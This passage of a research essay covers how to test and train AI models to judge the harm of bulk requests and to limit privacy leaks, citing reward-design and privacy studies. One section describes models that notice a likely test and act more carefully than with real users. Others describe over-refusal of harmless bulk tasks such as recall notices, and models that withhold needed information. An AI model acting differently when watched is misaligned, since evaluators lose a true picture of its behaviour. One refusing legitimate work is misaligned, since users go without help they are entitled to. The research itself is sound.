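A test could make the same request for 1, 10, 1,000 and 100,000 items, and pair it at each size with a legitimate bulk task that is as similar as possible. Nobody appears to have run this test.

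Suppose a housing company asks an agent to send one email for each of 1,000 faulty heaters in its flats. In one version, every email goes to a local safety office with two staff. In the other, each goes to the tenant who uses that heater. Both versions are honest and worded almost identically, but the first would swamp the office, while the second would give each tenant one useful warning. In the first version, a sensible agent would offer to send the office a single email listing the heaters.

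The table shows invented results for two imaginary models. Each figure is the percentage of runs in which the model sends separate emails as asked.

| Emails | Model A, to the office | Model A, to tenants | Model B, to the office | Model B, to tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 34% | 6% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 6% | 2% | 95% |

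Model A holds back because the number is large, while model B holds back because of the harm. Someone who tested only the emails to the office would find the models similar, since both almost always hold back at 100,000. The emails to tenants reveal the difference, because model A would send the warnings only 6% of the time at 100,000, and people would go on using dangerous heaters.

The score should also show where each model's behaviour changes. One measure is the number of emails at which the model complies half the time. For model A's emails to the office, compliance falls from 90% at 10 to 30% at 1,000, so it passes 50% two-thirds of the way down. Treating each tenfold increase as an equal step, that point is

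10 × 100^(2/3) ≈ 215 emails

The same calculation gives about 280 for model A's emails to tenants. Model B changes at about 65 emails to the office and never changes for tenants. These estimates are rough because 10 and 1,000 are so far apart, so a second round could add sizes such as 30, 100 and 300.

Running both versions of twenty task pairs ten times at each of four sizes would take 1,600 runs per model. The other pairs should include dossiers and scraping, though some pairs can't reach the largest size. For example, no clinic has 100,000 nurses.

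### Keeping everything else fixed

Large requests differ from small ones in ways unrelated to harm, such as length. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models refused to repeat some texts because they were too long, but accepted some of them after the researchers shortened them. A model asked to write 100,000 emails might refuse for the same reason. The heater test avoids this problem if the company supplies a template, a spreadsheet of heaters and a tool that sends the emails, because the model then has about the same amount to write however many emails the request involves.

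The test's wording also affects the result. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared how people and models responded when researchers spelled out the consequences of a choice. In a scenario about banning a controversial social media user, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. If the instruction mentioned two exhausted clerks, the test would mostly measure the model's reaction to that phrase. The size of the office should therefore appear on its contact page, where a careful agent could find it.

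Testers should also record compliance, questions, narrower offers and refusals separately. An agent that asks whether the office would accept a list does better than one that simply declines, but the two could look the same in a yes-or-no count of refusals.

A second set of runs could give the model the same 1,000 heaters in 100 batches of ten. If the model holds back when it gets all 1,000 at once but sends every batch of ten, it can judge a number it is given but doesn't keep count across batches.

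### Disagreement about the right answer

Scoring a model requires someone to decide what it should have done. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each detail as necessary or inappropriate while playing three people, one distrustful of organisations, one pragmatic and one unconcerned about privacy. They kept a label only if all three always agreed, which left out roughly 38% of the combinations of detail and task. This is a reasonable way to find clear violations, but it excludes disputed cases, where volume is hardest to judge. GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested, so it was scored partly against its own labels.

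The volunteers in the December dossier study disagreed about when an assistant should profile someone, so people would probably also disagree about how many nurses or emails are too many. A test could show the heater task to a panel that includes clerks, tenants and housing managers, and ask each person at what number separate emails become unreasonable. The test could then accept any number within the panel's range instead of requiring a single correct one. If the answers range from 10 to 100, model B's change at 65 is acceptable and model A's at 215 is too late.

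### Harm outside the transcript

A transcript records what an agent did, but not the effects on others. It might list 5,000 page requests without showing whether the website slowed down. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) therefore measures the load from AI search agents at the website's own server, and links it to particular ways the agents retrieve pages. A test of the heater emails could similarly use a dummy inbox and estimate how long two clerks would need to answer everything in it.

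Testing on live websites could cause the harm that researchers want to measure. *ClawBench* (2026), which has agents do everyday jobs on real sites, blocks the last irreversible step, such as submitting an order. The agents still load real pages, so the paper warns against high-volume traffic. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) used websites its researchers had built, but in extremely rare cases an agent went to a site outside the study. The researchers were watching and could have stopped it, but a test involving 100,000 pages should block outside access completely.

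Tests like this can't reproduce some harms. Sending 10,000 fake comments to a dummy inbox doesn't show whether they would have changed a regulator's mind. Researchers also shouldn't mark a model down for missing a total it had no access to, such as the number of requests split among 500 accounts. They would have to test the provider's monitoring instead.

### Models that suspect a test

Current models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, and a model that treats it as one may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. A test of volume is easy to recognise if the office has no history and the company requests exactly 1,000 emails. Less round numbers such as 1,130, a realistic website and only one email count per conversation would make the test less obvious.

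A developer could also take real requests, with the users' consent, and change only the quantity requested. This would be more convincing, but staff would have to handle private conversations. Researchers can compare runs in which a model's output mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Volunteers and invented people

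Compiling test dossiers on people who haven't consented would subject them to the harm the test is supposed to prevent. With consenting volunteers, researchers can check the facts and ask how much each one matters. The dossier study by Paleka and colleagues also went through an ethics review, according to 爱范儿. But volunteers, like the academics in Chen and colleagues' study, are unlikely to be typical, and people who are hiding from someone would probably not sign up.

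Consent also changes the right answer. If a volunteer wants the profile, the model does nothing wrong by helping, so researchers have to hide the consent from the model and judge its decision as though there were none. Recruiting 100,000 volunteers is also impractical.

Lermen and colleagues found another way to check whether a system can correctly match accounts that belong to the same person. They split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, treated the parts as separate accounts, and tested whether their system could match them. This provides many known answers without identifying anyone, but both parts come from the same site, so matching them may be easier than matching one person's accounts on different sites.

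Invented people can't be harmed, and researchers can create as many as they need and choose their secrets. But the invented lives may not be coherent. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided CIMemories for its main experiments partly because many of the memories made sense only alongside others. Invented people also have no real traces online, so an agent that searches for them finds nothing unless researchers build a small web for it to search.

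A model may also be less careful with obviously fictional people. *MyPCBench* (2026) fills a computer with the files of Michael Scott, a television character, and acknowledges that this can't show how agents behave around truly sensitive data. Researchers could use invented people for the large requests and a few dozen real volunteers for the small ones. If a model treats ten volunteers differently from ten invented people, its results for 1,000 invented people don't reliably predict how it would treat 1,000 real ones.

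## How can a model be trained to judge volume?

A developer that finds its model misjudges volume has to change the training, but the most common method, preference training, is poorly suited to this problem. People or AI models compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make the replies it scores highly more likely.

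### The 500th good letter

Suppose a bar owner asks a model for 500 letters to the council about late-night noise from a rival bar, each in a separate conversation and under a different name. The 500th letter is as clear and polite as the first. A rater who reads either one alone would give it nine out of ten, but a rater who knew about the other 499 might give the 500th only one.

The reward model has the same problem, because its score depends only on the request and the reply. The best it can do is predict the average score for letters it cannot tell apart. If one letter in 100 belongs to a flood, that average is

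0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 8.92

Training on this score works for residents who want one letter, but it does almost nothing to prevent large numbers of letters. Hiring more raters would not help, since they would lack the same information.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar limit in *PrivacyAlign*. They paid 599 people to compare pairs of messages that agents had written in privacy-sensitive situations. The raters read a short story, the user's instruction and the two messages, but not the agent's long record of tool calls. They marked a message as leaving out something important largely because the other message included it.

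Developers could show raters how many similar requests an account has made, such as 499 letters that day. Training would then teach the model to use this count whenever the provider supplies it. Models may need that training, since telling Gemini 2.5 Pro what an attacker had already asked helped little in the earlier test.

### Reasoning from a written policy

Another approach is to teach the model the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its early reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer:

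1. OpenAI trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave a model safety-related requests together with the relevant policy, and collected reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filtered out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removed the policy from the requests and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it, so that the model had to learn the policy's content.
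5. Reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning, using scores from the reward model.

The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. OpenAI also reported that the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations.

A policy could tell a model to work out what will exist when a job is finished. If the bar owner asked for all 500 letters in one message, a model trained to do this could reason that the council would believe 500 people had complained. But the training requests would have to include cases where the number matters, which it doesn't in OpenAI's example about Acme's employees.

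OpenAI no longer presents the method as sufficient. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says such techniques help but are "not a complete solution", because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It adds that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and that it can't cover every situation. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models.

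OpenAI admitted in October that its models still fell short of its updated Model Spec. The admission was about the document as a whole, so it doesn't show how well the models judge volume. The company was exploring new training methods to help models internalise the document's principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

### Rewarding appropriate disclosure

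Researchers have made more measurable progress on privacy. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to share what a task needs and withhold the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

GPT-4 invented 729 examples, each with a task, some facts the task required and some that would be inappropriate to share. The researchers used 590 for training, 66 to choose the best version of each model and 73 for the final test. The model first reasoned about whether each fact was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, and then wrote its message. A program searched the message for keywords and calculated

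reward = share of required keywords included − share of restricted keywords included

A message in the wrong format scored −1. Suppose a hotel booking requires four facts and the model also has five restricted ones. A message with all four required facts and one restricted fact, such as a diagnosis, scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Training improved all six models in the main experiment. The share of messages that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 37.5% to 50% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The gains also carried over to PrivacyLens, the earlier test of agents with simulated tools. Before training, between 39% and 52% of the helpful replies from four of these models leaked something sensitive. Instructions to reason about privacy reduced that to between 32% and 47%. Training reduced it further, but between 29% and 34% of helpful replies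 still leaked.

This reward can't teach a model about combinations, because it deducts the same amount for each restricted fact whatever else the message reveals. In the earlier example of the counselling appointment, the date, booking code and directory entry were harmless separately. If none of them is on the restricted list, a message that includes all three receives no penalty. The penalty also depends on the proportion of secrets revealed, so it is no larger for revealing ten out of 100 than for revealing one out of ten.

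Tamber and colleagues replaced the keywords with human judgement. During training, a judge model read what human raters had written about two messages, then compared new messages for the same situation. The researchers then counted how often a trained model included everything needed without leaking anything sensitive. With their reward, three small models did this in 27% to 33% of cases, compared with 22% to 26% with Lan's reward. GPT-5.5 did so in 63% of cases without either kind of training, so a better reward did not make up for a much weaker model.

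### Scoring a whole task

The natural remedy for an agent is to score everything it did during a task, but it is hard to tell which of its hundreds of steps is to blame.

A common method, which Lan's team used, is to run the same task several times and compare the scores. Suppose the agent that was checking a supplier makes four attempts of 300 steps each. Three stay on the subject and score 1, while the fourth ends with a dossier on the director's former wife and scores 0. The method subtracts the average, 0.75, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.433. Each step in the good attempts then gets +0.58, and each step in the bad one gets −1.73.

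All four attempts began by reading the company's accounts. That step gets a total of 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, or about zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The search for the former wife appears only in the bad attempt and keeps its full penalty, but so does every other step that happened to appear only there, including useful ones. The agent may need a great many attempts before training separates the harmful search from the other steps.

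Developers can get a clearer signal by charging each step for the harm it adds. If H(k) is the total harm after k steps, the charge for step k is

H(k) − H(k − 1)

and the charges add up to the final total. Suppose each step finds one fact about a person, and harm is the number of possible links between facts. The first fact costs nothing, the second costs 1 and the sixtieth costs 59, for a total of 1,770. Dividing that total equally would charge 29.5 for every fact, including the first, and could teach the agent not to start. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the harm after every step instead of once at the end.

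In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a similar way. Their agent answers questions using a company's private documents and the public web, while an outsider sees only its web searches. In one example, the agent searches twice for a supermarket's traffic growth in 2020. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and uses that number in a search for something else. Each search looks harmless, but from all three the outsider can guess that the supermarket's traffic grew by 15%.

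Training the agent only to answer correctly made it leak more. The researchers then added a penalty from a classifier, a small model that estimated how much each search revealed, alone and combined with the other searches. The share of tasks in which the outsider learned at least part of a private fact fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. This is the best evidence so far that training can teach a model to limit what its actions reveal in total.

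However, the penalty covered only searches. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tried it in a simulated shop where the agent could also chat with the shop's assistant, and the agent revealed private circumstances in the chat. An observer who had to choose between two possible descriptions of the customer was right about 90% of the time before training and 93% afterwards. A score for a whole task therefore has to include everything the affected people or companies receive.

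### Training on pairs

He and colleagues train an agent on pairs of situations that differ only in a private fact. In one pair, the user wants cheap gardening gloves in both versions, but in one their pension fund has collapsed and in the other they run a small side business. A separate model reads everything the shop receives and estimates which version is real. The agent earns a reward for completing the task and loses some of it when what the shop received points to the right version.

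After this training, the observer was correct about 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The agent completed 84% of its tasks, up from 59%, although the agent with the penalty on searches completed 91%. The shop's assistant asked a scripted question and the researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change.

Small leaks still add up. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is certainty, the observer's advantage rose from 4.5 after one session to 9.4 after eight. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a model's harmless replies carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal that secret.

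Similar pairs could teach a model about quantity, but identical behaviour across a pair would no longer always be right. With the faulty heaters, for example, an agent should send 1,000 separate emails to tenants but not to the safety office. The training should include the tenant case, because without it an agent could learn only to hold back above 100 emails and still get every case right.

Other pairs could vary the purpose. The model should write 500 reviews for a programmer who needs them to test a website, but not for a shop that wants to post them. If the only difference were the phrase "for testing", the model might learn to comply whenever it sees that phrase. In some training cases, the facts should therefore contradict the stated purpose, as when a user says the reviews are for testing but asks the agent to post them on the live site.

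Nobody appears to have published results from training on pairs like these. A developer who tries it should leave some kinds of task out of the training, then test whether the model also judges volume well on those.

### What training can damage

Models often learn to protect privacy by saying less. When Tamber and colleagues used Lan's reward on a small Nemotron model, the share of messages that leaked private information fell from 56% to 38%, but the share that left out needed information rose from 53% to 62%. In their own training, they had to penalise very short messages, because an almost empty message leaks nothing. The effect was more extreme in a study by He and colleagues, who penalised an agent for mentioning private details. The agent soon almost stopped mentioning them, but an observer could still infer them until the agent stopped answering a shop's assistant altogether.

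Instructions alone can have a similar effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). Tamber and colleagues got better results from six newer commercial models. Privacy instructions raised the share of messages that neither revealed too much nor left out needed information by 4 to 11 percentage points, although three of the models left out needed information more often.

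No study seems to have measured whether safety training makes models more cautious about a request just because it involves a large number. But safety training can make them react to superficial features. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". A number like 10,000 is at least as easy to notice as a phrase, so a model trained mainly on abusive bulk requests could learn to refuse harmless ones too, such as requests for product recall notices.

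Good judgement in short exercises may also not carry over to long tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports substantially higher risks when fixed privacy tests were turned into live interactions between agents. More practice at reasoning doesn't guarantee better judgement either. After Lan's training, a version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 model got 45% of the test messages completely right, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary version. Lan suspects that the reasoning version's earlier training had concentrated too much on science and code.

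### Partial help instead of refusal

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI changed what the company rewards in a model's replies. Their method, safe completion, scores each reply from 0 to 1 on safety and on helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A reply can count as helpful if it offers a good alternative to what the user requested.

Suppose a user asks for the names and careers of all 40 nurses at a clinic. With invented scores, three possible replies might compare as follows:

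| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The number of nurses who left each year | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The narrower answer wins, so training would encourage the kind of help that suits many bulk requests.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the replies from a model trained this way as safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the method, also made less severe mistakes than o3. Among unsafe replies to questions about biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's could do moderate or severe harm, compared with 43% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differed in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

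But the scores depend only on the request and the final reply, as in preference training. Someone who asks about the 40 nurses in 40 conversations could get 40 replies that each earn a high reward. Later work doesn't necessarily address this. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Scraping and mass content

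All these results concern privacy or dangerous information. Similar training could plausibly work for scraping or mass content, but that is still a guess.

Scraping may be the easier of the two, because a developer can measure the harm directly on a simulated website. The developer could reward an agent for finding the right answer and subtract points for every second it makes other visitors wait. The agent might learn to guess instead of opening pages, so the developer would need to check its answers.

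For mass content, the training would need separate measures of overload and deception. Overload could be measured by the staff time needed to read everything, and deception by the number of apparent writers minus the number of actual writers. The deception measure would be 9,999 if one campaigner sent 10,000 comments under different names, and zero if 10,000 residents sent one each.

A simulator can supply the true number of people, but a model talking to one user usually can't find out that number. If a developer trains a model with a count of each account's similar requests, the developer has to supply that count in the finished product too. Otherwise the model will have learned to rely on information it never receives.
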